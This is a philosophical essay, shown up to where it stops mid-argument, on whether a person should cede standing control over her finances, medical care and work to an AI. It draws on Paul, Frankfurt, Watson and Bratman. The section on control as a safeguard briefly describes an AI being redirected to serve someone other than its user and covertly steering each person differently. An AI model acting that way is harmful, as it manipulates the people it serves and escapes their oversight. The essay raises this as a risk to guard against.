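# Second-order preferences about governing oneself or deferring to AI

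## The choice to cede control and why its results cannot be valued in advance

Ceding control to an AI means giving it standing authority over a range of decisions, in a way that is hard to take back. Disagreements about whether to do this are often about results, such as whether people would be richer or healthier if the AI decided for them. But some people want to keep making their own decisions even if an AI would make better ones, and others, after thinking it over, want the better judge to decide. Philosophers have long debated the ideas behind both attitudes in work on autonomy, authority and rational choice. These attitudes matter most when nobody can say beforehand how good or bad the results of ceding control will be, because comparing results then gives little guidance.

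Suppose a woman named Maya is forty-four. She has some savings, a heart condition that needs non-urgent treatment, and a job in a planning office that she mostly likes. She can sign an agreement that puts an AI in charge of her money, medical treatment and work. It would invest and spend for her, choose her treatments and consent to them in her name, and accept or refuse jobs, even ones that meant changing careers. She has decent evidence that it decides better than she does on many separate questions, such as which fund to hold or which drug to try first. But she has no clear idea how good or bad the next thirty years would be with the AI in charge. She also could not easily back out, because the agreement has long notice periods, surgery cannot be undone, and after a few years she would be badly out of practice at running her own affairs.

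Maya could use the same system without ceding control. If she uses it only for advice, the AI might recommend a drug, and she decides whether to take it. Under revocable delegation, it might move her savings every month without asking, but she keeps the power to review what it did and promptly switch it off. Ceding control removes that power or makes it very hard to use. Delegating and ceding differ by degree, and people can drift from one to the other. After ten years without reading a bank statement, Maya may still have the legal right to take back her savings but no longer be able to manage them.

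Taking advice can also become delegation. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, distinguishes decisions a person makes with an AI's help from those the AI makes in her place. He imagines someone torn between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher, where neither career is better overall but they are not equally good. In Villiger's view, if she asks a chatbot and does whatever it says, she has not acted on a reason of her own, but she has if she recognises and adopts a consideration in its text. Even someone who follows advice blindly can stop later, whereas Maya cannot once she has signed.

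### The missing number

The usual way to compare risky options is the expected-utility rule. List the outcomes that an option could lead to. Give each outcome a value (its utility) and a probability, multiply the two, and add up the products:

$$EU(\text{option}) = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with a 50% chance of winning and a payout of $105 on top of the stake. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50, or $2.50. Not betting has an expected value of $0, so betting is the better choice under this rule.

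Suppose Maya values keeping control at 50 on her own scale. Assume, generously, that she knows life under the AI has a 70% chance of going well and a 30% chance of going badly, and that the bad outcome is worth 0. If the good outcome is worth 80, ceding control is worth 56 and she should sign, but if it is worth 70, ceding control is worth 49 and she should not. Her decision therefore depends on whether a life she has never lived is worth 70 or 80, and she has no obvious way to find out.

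Not knowing how much an outcome would be worth is a different problem from not knowing how likely it is. Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax picks the option with the best possible outcome. But as Paul (2015) points out in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, these rules also need values as inputs. Maximin needs less than an expected-value calculation does, since Maya would only have to rank the two worst cases. She might manage that if the worst case under the AI is ruin, but she will find it much harder if the worst case is a comfortable life that she may or may not find empty.

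### Why the number is missing

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has given the best-known account of why someone might be unable to value the results of a choice in advance. Her main example is having a first child, and she distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person.

An experience is epistemically transformative when a person cannot know what it is like before having it. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour there. When Mary first sees red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul argues that before then, Mary cannot know whether she will find red joyful or frightening, and even if someone told her she would be frightened, she would not know how intense the fear would be. She therefore cannot put a value on leaving the room. Paul thinks prospective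 parents are in the same position and cannot determine the relevant values "with any degree of accuracy at all."

Maya has never lived as an adult with all her major decisions made for her. She might find it restful, or it might feel like decades of waiting. She has some relevant experience, since her parents were in charge when she was a child and she has followed doctors' orders without much argument. Paul's view can allow for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul told a critic who had helped bring up younger relatives that such a person may already know what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent would not transform that person. Whether ceding control is epistemically transformative may therefore vary from person to person. For example, someone who has spent twenty years in a monastery under a rule of obedience knows more about ceding control than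 Maya does.

An experience is personally transformative when it changes what a person fundamentally cares about. The central worry in Paul (2019), *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, is that the chooser does not know the future self she is choosing to become and usually cannot go back. Suppose that five years after ceding control to the AI, Maya has stopped caring about her career, which the AI has replaced with easier and better-paid work, and cares a great deal about calm. Present Maya rates that life 40, below the 50 she gives her current one, while the later Maya rates it 90.

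Even if Maya knew both numbers, she would still have to decide how much each self counts. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has proposed combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into one weighted total. If present Maya has weight *w* and later Maya has the rest, the life under the AI is worth 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which is more than 50 whenever *w* is below 0.8. Maya can't learn from a forecast what *w* should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the proposal treats a person's future selves like third parties and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that one self's 40 and another's 90 are on the same scale.

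Putting an AI in charge adds another difficulty, because the system that serves Maya's preferences may also change them. Villiger gives the example of film recommendations. A recommender's predictions can become more accurate because the system has learned what a viewer likes, or because the viewer has seen so many films of one type that she has come to like them. If Maya reports in five years that the AI's choices suit her very well, we will not be able to tell from her report whether the AI learned her preferences or changed them.

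### How much can she estimate anyway?

Many philosophers think that Paul overstates how little people can know about the value of new experiences. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) makes the main reply, which separates knowing what an experience is like from estimating how valuable it is. Most people have never been tortured and do not know what it is like, yet they can tell that it would be very bad. In an example from the paper, Mary reads about a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Thousands of customers have gone in and had an experience that was new to them, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to go in.

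Testimony is often mixed, but this need not prevent a rational choice either. If half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can split her confidence evenly between the two outcomes and then decide according to her taste for risk. Dougherty and colleagues add that people can learn about value by watching how others behave and by drawing on experiences that are similar in some respects. They also think that Paul's argument would rule out far too many choices. Accepting a first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so it could not be rational if nobody can put a value on parenthood.

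Some empirical evidence supports this side. Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is weaker support if people forecast badly in both cases. The survey also shows that Paul's argument depends heavily on the value of lived experience. Her critics say that other values, such as moral ones, can be enough to decide on. Paul answers that the unknown value of the experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Maya cares about more than how her life feels, since money and a working heart have value whatever it is like to have them, and she can estimate some of that value.

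Paul's other answer concerns authenticity. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you they love it. She grants that their testimony is informative. But the friends now have the preferences of vampires, and a choice based only on how people in general respond leaves out the chooser's own point of view. The point about changed preferences seems right and applies to Maya, who should wonder whether people contented under an AI's authority were contented by the standards she holds now. The point about the chooser's own view is less convincing as an argument that Maya cannot estimate anything, because a choice based on other people's evidence may be less fully one's own and still be sensible.

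If the AI predicts so well, Maya might try to get the missing value by asking it how she would like being governed by it. Villiger considers a similar proposal from medicine, a "personalized patient preference predictor" that would use a patient's emails and posts to infer which treatment the patient would want. He thinks it faces a dilemma. If the prediction draws on people who have lived through the outcome, it reflects their values rather than the patient's. If it draws on the patient's own past, it reflects the patient's values, but not about this outcome. He also notes that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so Maya could not interpret a score of 80 for a stranger's life until she had matched two points on the stranger's scale with two on her own.

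Dougherty and colleagues could fairly answer that people learn from imperfect comparisons all the time, and that an accurate prediction is useful wherever it comes from. Maya's deeper problem is a shortage of data. There are many parents, and researchers have surveyed them for decades, yet Paul still found the evidence on whether children make people happier mixed and controversial. Almost no one has spent thirty years under an AI with authority over their money, body and work, so Maya has hardly anyone's experience to learn from.

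From here on, it is best to treat Maya's ignorance as serious but not total. She can rule some things out. Perhaps she can say that a good life under the AI would be worth between 40 and 90, and a bad one between −100 and 20. With the same 70% and 30% as before, the expected value of ceding control then lies anywhere from −2 to 69. Keeping control is worth 50, which falls inside that range, so the calculation does not settle which option is better. If better evidence narrowed the range until it lay wholly above or below 50, she could decide on the results alone.

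### Preferences about what happens and preferences about who decides

Maya wants her savings to grow, her heart to stay healthy, and her work to be interesting. These are first-order preferences, or preferences about what happens, and the expected-utility calculation is meant to add them up.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, or about who turns those preferences into decisions and how. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't has the kind of second-order preference that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of what a person is. Someone who wants to choose her own surgeon, but admits that her sister would choose a better one, has a second-order preference about who decides.

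Maya might have either of two preferences about who decides. She might prefer to govern herself, remaining the one who decides about her money, treatment and work, or she might prefer, after reflection, that a better judge decide. Both preferences involve more than a prediction about who would get better results. If Maya wants to keep control only because she expects to handle her money better than the AI would, then proof that she is wrong should change her mind, because she has only a first-order preference for more money and a belief about how to get it. A preference for self-government would survive the proof, though she might admit that acting on it would leave her worse off. Similarly, a preference to defer includes the thought that decisions ought to go to whoever judges best, even when that is somebody else, and not just a hunch that the AI will make her rich.

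Paul, too, thinks that when people cannot know the value of an experience in advance, they should choose on another basis, which for her is whether they want to discover who they will become. Maya could instead choose by her preference about who decides. One clear advantage is that she can find out a good deal about this preference now, by thinking and by noticing how she reacts when other people make decisions for her, whereas she could learn what thirty years under the AI are worth only by living them. But the preference can settle the choice only if it gives her sufficient reason to sign or refuse without any estimate of which life will be better.

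## How Frankfurt's account separates a desire from its endorsement

Maya wants to make the final decision about her heart treatment. She may endorse that wish after thinking it over, or she may simply have it, as some people grip the door handle whenever someone else is driving. The difference matters if her preference about who decides is to count in her choice. Few people would turn down better medical care to satisfy a reflex they would gladly lose. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of this difference.

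### The will and the three addicts

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. He uses "want" broadly, so a person can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that she wants it, and while wanting something else more. Many of these desires never lead to action, but when one moves a person "all the way to action", Frankfurt calls it her will. Suppose Maya wants to walk to work and also wants to take the bus. If her desire to take the bus moves her to take it, that desire is her will, even if she had firmly intended to walk.

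People can also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he understands his patients better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly lock it away before the craving came. In another example, a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, because the man wants a particular desire to be his will. He must already want to concentrate, at least a little, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug.

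Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are his main examples, though he allows that some adults may be wantons, or may act wantonly some of the time. Wantons may reason very well about how to get what they want, but they do not care which of their desires moves them. For Frankfurt, caring about this is what makes someone a person, although only a rational creature could do so.

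Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may feel just as torn, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

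For Frankfurt, a person has freedom of the will when she is free to have the will she wants. None of the addicts has this freedom, since their craving will move them to take the drug whatever else they want. But Frankfurt thinks that the willing addict still takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, even though he has no real alternative, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

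Endorsement in this sense requires little. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions need not reflect a moral view, and that people may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He often speaks of a person "identifying" with a desire, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls ambiguous. If identifying with a desire means acknowledging that one has it, then the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, then people do not identify with many traits that are plainly their own, because most people do not fully approve of themselves.

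### Why stop at the second level?

Suppose Maya wants to keep control and also wants that desire to move her, which is a second-order volition. Then she remembers her father, who was still mending his own roof at eighty and despised people who paid others to do things, and she wonders whether she wants to be moved by a pride in independence that she got from him. If her second-order volition needs the backing of a third-order one, then the third needs a fourth, and she never finishes endorsing anything. If it doesn't need backing, we still need an explanation of why her first-order desire did.

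Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971 and granted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but he thought a person could end it without cutting it off arbitrarily. When the man who wants to concentrate on his work commits himself decisively to that desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If someone asks whether he wants to want to concentrate, he can properly reply that the question does not arise.

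Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that this answer fails because second-order volitions are themselves only desires. If Maya wants to keep control, wants to hand it over, and also wants the first desire to win, she has three desires instead of two. Nothing so far explains why the third has any special claim to be *her* view. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires, and care no more about which of them prevails than the wanton addict cares whether his craving does. Watson also thought that the "decisive commitment" is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go up another level.

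Watson proposes distinguishing what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket while seeing nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. She acts unfreely when her desires move her independently of those values. Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of practical thinking wrong. People usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, and only afterwards, if at all, ask which of their desires they want to act on. Once Maya has judged that walking to work is best, she will naturally want her desire to walk to be the one she acts on.

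Watson argues that values have a better claim than desires to represent a person because nobody can step back from all her values at once. Maya can reject one value only from the standpoint of others, and once she has rejected it, it is no longer one of hers. This helps with the memory of her father. Watson observes that someone raised to think divorce is wicked may remain averse to it long after she stops seeing any justification for staying married. Maya's dislike of being helped may be a similar leftover, even if she describes it in terms of dignity and self-respect.

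A person's value judgements do not always determine which desires they endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes an example in which Frankfurt imagines concluding that it is not desirable for him to seek his children's well-being. He suspects that he would go on loving them anyway, and he denies that this would show he had become alienated from his love.

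Watson's proposal is also hard for Maya to use because it relies on her judging which alternative is more worthwhile, all things considered. She can't finish that judgement when she can't say what a life under the AI is worth. Even if she values deciding for herself as one consideration, she still has to weigh it against a life whose worth she can't estimate.

### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

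Frankfurt returned to the regress in his 1987 paper "Identification and Wholeheartedness". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he now defined a decisive commitment as one that a person makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to go on deliberating. He compares her to someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total. She could go on checking forever, but if she is confident that another check would give the same result, stopping isn't arbitrary. She could still be wrong, as anyone can be after deliberating.

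The comparison answers part of Watson's complaint by showing that one can have a reason to stop reflecting without having reached a special top level. But the person checking the sum is confident that her total is correct, and a commitment has no correct answer to match. If Maya stops because she expects more reflection to leave her preference unchanged, she has good reason to think that it is settled, but no similar assurance that it is a good preference to have.

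Frankfurt also held that a person who makes this kind of decision is trying to overcome a division within herself, and that her commitment then limits which later preferences she will act on. If Maya decides wholeheartedly to keep control, she stops treating every good report about the AI as a reason to reconsider.

In 1992 Frankfurt shifted the emphasis from decision to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" in response to the force of one's motives. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is just the lack of any inclination to change one's desires, not a further attitude that might itself need endorsing. But a person may be free of restlessness because she is depressed or worn out. If Maya stopped minding who ran her life after a year of chest pain and poor sleep, her calm would be weak evidence that she endorsed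 the arrangement.

Frankfurt later emphasized what people care about and love. A mother may find that she cannot bring herself to give up her child even when she thinks she ought to. Frankfurt calls this a "volitional necessity" and takes it as the best indication of where a person stands. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, notes the odd result that this ties autonomy to limits on what a person can choose. On this view, if Maya found herself unable to sign, she might be discovering what matters to her rather than failing at self-control. But her inability could also come from a phobia about paperwork, so she would need to ask whether she wants to be free of it. The dissertation *Identification and Autonomy* objects that these revisions make Frankfurt's notion of identification so broad that it no longer distinguishes the desires that are a person's own.

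### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, instead explains why some attitudes represent where a person stands by looking at what people treat as reasons when they deliberate. Someone may want revenge for years and yet have a settled policy of never treating that desire as a reason to do anything. Another person may have a policy of giving her desire to paint a lot of weight, even when painting earns her nothing.

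A policy, in Bratman's sense, is a general intention and not just a strong desire. People can have conflicting desires without being irrational, but they are under pressure to make their intentions fit together, and they do not normally reconsider them every day. A policy about which desires to count therefore connects what a person thinks and does now with what she thinks and does years later. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such connections help to make someone the same person over time, and Bratman holds that they give these policies their authority. He also requires a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction, in which the person has no other such policy that challenges this one.

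This answers Watson better than the appeal to higher levels does, because a policy about which desires count governs how competing desires figure in deliberation rather than competing with them. Bratman's view also suits people in Maya's position, since she can adopt a policy without first establishing which life is better. She might decide to give some weight to the fact that she would be choosing a treatment herself, or to give that fact no weight in technical matters.

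The view's condition about rival policies can miss a person's resistance to his own policy. A man can keep to a strict policy about food for twenty years and come to feel that it is stifling him, yet have no rival policy. Frankfurt's test of resistance would detect this. It seems most reasonable to combine the two and say that Maya endorses a preference when it has survived her reflection, she has a stable policy of giving it weight, and she is neither fighting it nor merely too tired to fight it. She can look for evidence of this by recalling whether she insisted on choosing for herself when it was inconvenient, and whether she was glad afterwards.

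Bratman's policies, however, are rules for a person's own deliberation. If Maya ceded control to the AI, she would deliberate much less, so she would have few occasions to apply a policy of deferring to it about treatment.

### Three meanings of "I want to govern myself"

So far, "wanting to govern oneself" has covered several different wishes. Maya might want (a) certain motives to move her, (b) her preferences to form in a certain way, or (c) to make the decisions herself. A preference to defer can take the same forms.

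| Reading | Preference for self-government | Preference to defer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Which motives move her | When she chooses a job, Maya wants to act from interest in the work and not from fear of being poor | When the AI advises her, Maya wants to act from respect for the evidence and not from pride |
| (b) How her preferences form | She wants her tastes to grow out of her own experience and reflection | She wants a wiser judge to help shape what she cares about |
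| (c) Who decides | She wants to be the one who accepts or refuses the job | She wants the AI to accept or refuse it |

Only (a) is a second-order volition in Frankfurt's strict sense, because only there does Maya want a particular desire to be her will. The wish in (b) is about where her preferences come from, and the wish in (c) is about a procedure. For example, a voter may want to cast her vote even though she knows her candidate will win without it, and she need not have any view about which of her desires should move her when she votes. By Frankfurt's 1971 definition, (c) would be a first-order desire, since it is a desire to do something, namely to decide. It is second-order only in a wider sense that includes preferences about who turns one's other preferences into decisions.

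Wanting to decide, as in (c), overlaps with wanting one's own judgement to be effective, as in (a), but they are different desires. If Maya wants her considered view of a drug to be what leads her to take it or refuse it, she can't get that while the AI consents on her behalf. But someone can have all of (c) and still lack (a). A gambler who lives alone and answers to nobody has the last word on every pound he owns, yet each evening he acts on a craving that he wishes didn't move him. He might hand his bank cards to his sister for that reason, giving up (c) to get (a).

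Maya could instead lose freedom of action without losing freedom of the will, which Frankfurt argues is possible. Someone who does not know that she has lost the power to act on her desires may still form them as freely as before. Maya would know, and that would affect what she wanted. But ten years after signing, she might be patient and generous, moved in her small daily choices by the motives she wants to be moved by. She would have the will she wants, despite having made no major decisions since signing. If she still minded not making them, Frankfurt's account could describe her complaint only as a loss of freedom of action, because she wants to decide and cannot.

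His account helps with (c) in one important way, by letting Maya ask whether she wants to be moved by her wish to decide, as the unwilling addict asks about his craving. She may feel alarmed whenever anybody else handles her money and want to be rid of that alarm. Or she may want to be someone who acts on her wish to decide, and think she would lose something if she stopped caring who decided. Her desire might be equally strong in both cases, but she endorses it only in the second. The same test applies to a wish to hand over decisions, which may express respect for good judgement or just weariness with forms.

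Maya's endorsement of her wish to decide shows that the wish is her own. But because people may form second-order volitions on any basis or none, her endorsement does not settle whether the wish gives her a strong reason to refuse better treatment. Nor does it show that other people must respect the wish. That claim belongs to another idea of autonomy, as a set of rights expressing a person's sovereignty over herself. This is one of four meanings of "autonomy" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. This sovereignty is much closer to (c) than anything in Frankfurt's hierarchy is.

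Frankfurt has less to offer someone with the wish in (b), because he does not think the origin of a desire settles whether it is one's own. He says his willing addict could be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. The philosopher John Christman disagrees. He holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. If Maya cares about (b), Christman's test is closer to what she wants than Frankfurt's. It also bears on whether her endorsement counts if the AI produced it. Frankfurt's account can still help her tell whether she endorses the wish in (b), as it can with any other wish.

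A footnote in the 1971 paper comes closest to describing a preference to defer. Frankfurt imagines a man, A, who admires B so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves B, without knowing what that desire is. Frankfurt treats this case as non-standard because A may not yet have the desire he wants as his will, and leaves open whether it is a real exception to his account. A resembles someone who trusts a better judge before hearing the verdict, but he also wants to share B's desire and act on it himself. Maya, by contrast, can cede control of her treatment without ever wanting the drug that the AI picks. She endorses the arrangement, but whether someone who endorses such an arrangement still governs herself is a further question.

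### When Maya holds both preferences

Suppose now that Maya wants to remain the one who decides and also believes that decisions should go to whoever judges best. Both concerns are considered ones. She has turned down jobs to stay her own boss, and on an appointments panel she insisted that the better candidate get the post over a friend. She wants to be moved by both concerns, but the agreement in front of her makes her choose between them.

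A conflict among second-order desires is worse than wanting both to walk and to take the bus. Frankfurt warns that someone who doesn't resolve it may have no second-order volition, because she has no settled preference about which first-order desire should be her will. If the conflict is severe, she may be unable to act, or may act while feeling like a bystander. Watson allows that a person can have more than one standpoint, but he suspects that when the split is bad enough, having several is the same as having none. Maya might put off the decision for months and then sign on a day when her chest hurts. We could tell from her signature which desire was stronger that day, but little about what she endorses.

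To resolve the conflict wholeheartedly, she would have to do more than act on the stronger desire. Frankfurt describes two ways of doing this. One is to keep both concerns but rank them. For instance, she might conclude that good judgement matters most where decisions are technical and mistakes are expensive, and that deciding for herself matters most in her work. She could use this ranking to decide if the AI could take over her money alone. If the agreement is all or nothing, she still has to say which concern takes priority across everything it covers.

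Alternatively, she might reject one of the concerns. She could conclude that her wish to decide is only her father's pride, or that her respect for better judgement should guide her on appointments panels, where other people's interests are at stake, but not in how she lives her own life. The rejected desire may persist. The unwilling addict still craves the drug, but he is not ambivalent, because he sides entirely against the craving. Maya could likewise refuse to sign and still feel a pang whenever the AI would have picked a better fund.

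She can't make herself wholehearted just by deciding to be. A person may announce that she has made up her mind and find a week later that she hasn't, because the concern she meant to reject still seems to her a good reason. Signing would commit her legally for years, but it wouldn't by itself end the division.

Some philosophers doubt that Maya should want her ambivalence to end. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, define wholeheartedness as the absence of ambivalence and argue that it is not an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism from Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who thinks ambivalence is often inescapable for people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. On this view, Maya's ambivalence may be a fair response to two things that both matter.

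This criticism seems right about how to live with conflicting values, but Maya still has to decide whether to sign. She could do so without becoming wholehearted, perhaps by adopting a policy in Bratman's sense that gives one concern priority in this decision while still caring about both. If she cannot do even that, she does not yet have a single endorsed preference about who decides, so she cannot use one in place of the missing estimate of results.

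## The preference to remain self-governing

Suppose Maya gets past her ambivalence and endorses her wish to keep control, and a friend asks why she wants it. Maya might say that control protects her from the AI's mistakes and from anyone who might misuse the AI. She might worry that her judgement would fade if she stopped using it. Or she might simply want to decide for herself how she lives. She can hold all these reasons at once, but she should distinguish them, because some are much weaker than others if the AI really does decide better.

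### Control as a safeguard

Maya reads her bank statements, and last year she noticed that an insurer had charged her twice. If she hands control of her money to an AI and stops reading the statements, she won't catch the next mistake.

An AI that decides better on average will still make mistakes, but Maya's power to overrule it helps only if she can tell when it has made one. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that this is unusually hard with AI. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. AI systems rarely give such warning signs and can be wrong while reporting high confidence, so people tend to rely on them too much or too little.

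Suppose the AI picks the best drug in 95 cases out of 100, and Maya overrules ten of its choices. Assume that each time she overrules it, she either corrects a mistake or spoils a good choice. If two of the ten were mistakes, she ends up with 89 good choices instead of 95. She would have to catch all five of the AI's mistakes to break even. So keeping the final say could make her results worse even though the AI is fallible.

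Control may be more useful against abuse. An AI can be very good at getting results that somebody other than Maya wants. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) asks who controls such a system and whose agent it is. He notes that a health agency might want to confront people with gruesome warnings about sugary drinks, but hardly anyone would buy an assistant that did this to them. He also worries about a central authority that tailors its influence to each person. People can discuss and object to a warning label that everyone sees, but if Maya's AI steers her one way and her neighbour's AI steers him another, they may never notice. To protect herself, Maya has to notice when the AI has stopped acting in her interest and still be able to switch it off, but she doesn't have to be better than it at choosing drugs.

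Maya would no longer need control as a safeguard if the AI decided better than she does, would keep doing so for thirty years, and nobody could redirect it to other purposes. Her evidence is far from showing this, since it covers separate questions and the agreement would bind her for decades. But the worry that the AI might get worse or be misused is about what will happen to her, so it is a first-order reason. It supports asking for outside audits, a short notice period, or a second system that checks the first. If those protected her better than her own vigilance, she should prefer them.

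### Control as practice

People lose abilities they don't use, and Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence of this from several professions. Financial professionals who relied on decision-support systems reported that they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, AI prompts helped students give useful feedback on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers took the prompts away. That study did not follow the students for long, so they may never have learned the skill in the first place. The tasks in all of these studies are also much narrower than running one's own life.

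People may not need an ability that something else reliably supplies. Most of us are worse at mental arithmetic than we would be without calculators, and few of us mind. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who gets worse at writing code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with AI. The same could be true of Maya's skill at picking funds.

Maya would find some other abilities harder to give up. She needs judgement to tell whether the AI still serves her. She may also need to make decisions herself, if Koralus is right that people partly discover their values by deciding. She might learn how much she wants to work outdoors only when she has to choose between a promotion and a job with the parks department. If the AI accepts the parks job for her, she may enjoy it without ever having asked herself how much she wanted to work outdoors.

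Koralus also gives an example from pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension that required little or no planning from them. Later reforms required people to plan, and he thinks the older schemes had probably left them less able to do so. He concludes that we should judge an arrangement by how it affects people's ability to adapt, not just by its current results. A defender of the AI could answer that the AI will do the adapting, which is fair if the AI stays in place and copes with change better than people do. But good results under present conditions don't show that either is true.

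Moral judgement may depend on practice even more than financial judgement does. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial observer would see it, and that they improve with practice. The essay compares leaving moral judgement to an AI with having someone else go to the gym for you. In one example, a small child asks a parent why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. An AI might explain fairness more clearly, but the parent would lose the chance to work out an explanation for this particular child, and the essay argues that this effort develops both of them.

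This reason would still apply if an AI made better decisions than Maya, since nobody else can practise judgement for her. But she could get that practice from her friendships and from how she treats her colleagues, and let the AI manage her savings. She could also write down which medical treatment she would choose before seeing the AI's choice. That might keep her medical knowledge fresh, though it would probably do less for her courage, because nothing would depend on her answer. The value of practice therefore gives her a reason to keep making some real decisions, but not to keep final authority over everything.

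### Control for its own sake

Suppose the AI almost never errs, nobody can misuse it, and Maya keeps her judgement sharp in other ways. She might still refuse to sign because she wants her life to be her own, and she thinks making her own decisions is part of what makes it hers.

Suppose two women each leave an office job at fifty to run a plant nursery, and they end up equally happy and with the same amount of money. The first decided to leave after several bad nights and a row with her brother. The second learned that she was leaving when the AI told her it had accepted an offer. The first woman can explain why she left by giving the reasons she acted on. The second can explain why the AI thought the nursery would suit her, and she may agree completely, but she didn't act on those reasons herself. If the first woman seems to have something the second lacks, it must be something other than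 money or happiness.

For some actions, the person's own decision is part of what is valuable, so an AI can't supply the same thing by deciding better. Suppose Maya has hurt her sister, and an AI writes and sends a perfect apology without asking Maya. Her sister wanted Maya to apologise, and Maya hasn't, however good the wording is. Promising, forgiving and agreeing to marry are similar. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* extends this to many of our choices, which it says matter mainly for how they express who we are and whom we stand in relation to. This seems plausible for Maya's work, which takes up most of her day and shapes what she becomes good at. It is less plausible for her choice between two heart drugs, and hardly plausible for her choice between two index funds.

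Maya can value control for its own sake and still accept help. Koralus understands autonomy as ownership of one's judgements, and he thinks outside influence can leave this ownership intact. On his view, people aim for judgements that would stay the same, by their own lights, if they considered further relevant questions. His example is a man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a nearby restaurant, and who would order the same if he stopped to think. A banner showing what is most popular in his area might make him worry about missing out and order something else. He probably wouldn't make that choice on reflection, so the banner has interfered with his judgement even though every option is still available. A good philosophy tutor also changes what people think, but by raising questions they can answer for themselves, and they may well end up disagreeing with the tutor.

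Maya could use an AI the way a student uses such a tutor. It might ask her how she would cope with a drug's side effects at work, and if she changed her mind as a result, the new judgement would be hers. If she cedes control, the AI might choose exactly the drug she would have settled on after all the right questions. That could be a very good choice for her by Koralus's standard, but she need not have formed any judgement of her own about it.

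The preference to remain self-governing is a reason to keep control no matter how well the AI decides. It is close to a preference for what the philosopher David Enoch calls sovereignty, which is having the last word on one's own affairs. But this doesn't settle how much the preference weighs against a healthier or richer life.

### Does this put process above results?

Critics can accuse Maya of caring more about how decisions are made than about how they affect people. Suppose she chooses her own drug, chooses badly, and spends a month in hospital while her sister looks after the house. When her sister asks what she gained by deciding for herself, Maya can only say that she made the decision. Her critics think she is making the same mistake as a patient who cares more about which form the doctor used than about whether the treatment worked.

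*Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out this charge before rejecting it. The essay begins with a 2024 internet meme about "Claude Boys", students who supposedly asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude what to do at every turn. A serious defender of such deference, it suggests, could argue that people eat and drink too much and often fail to get what they want. If they do better and report being more satisfied when AI guides them, then preferring autonomy looks like a bias, or "a fetishization of process over results". The defender could add that people's actual choices show they care more about good outcomes than about being free to choose.

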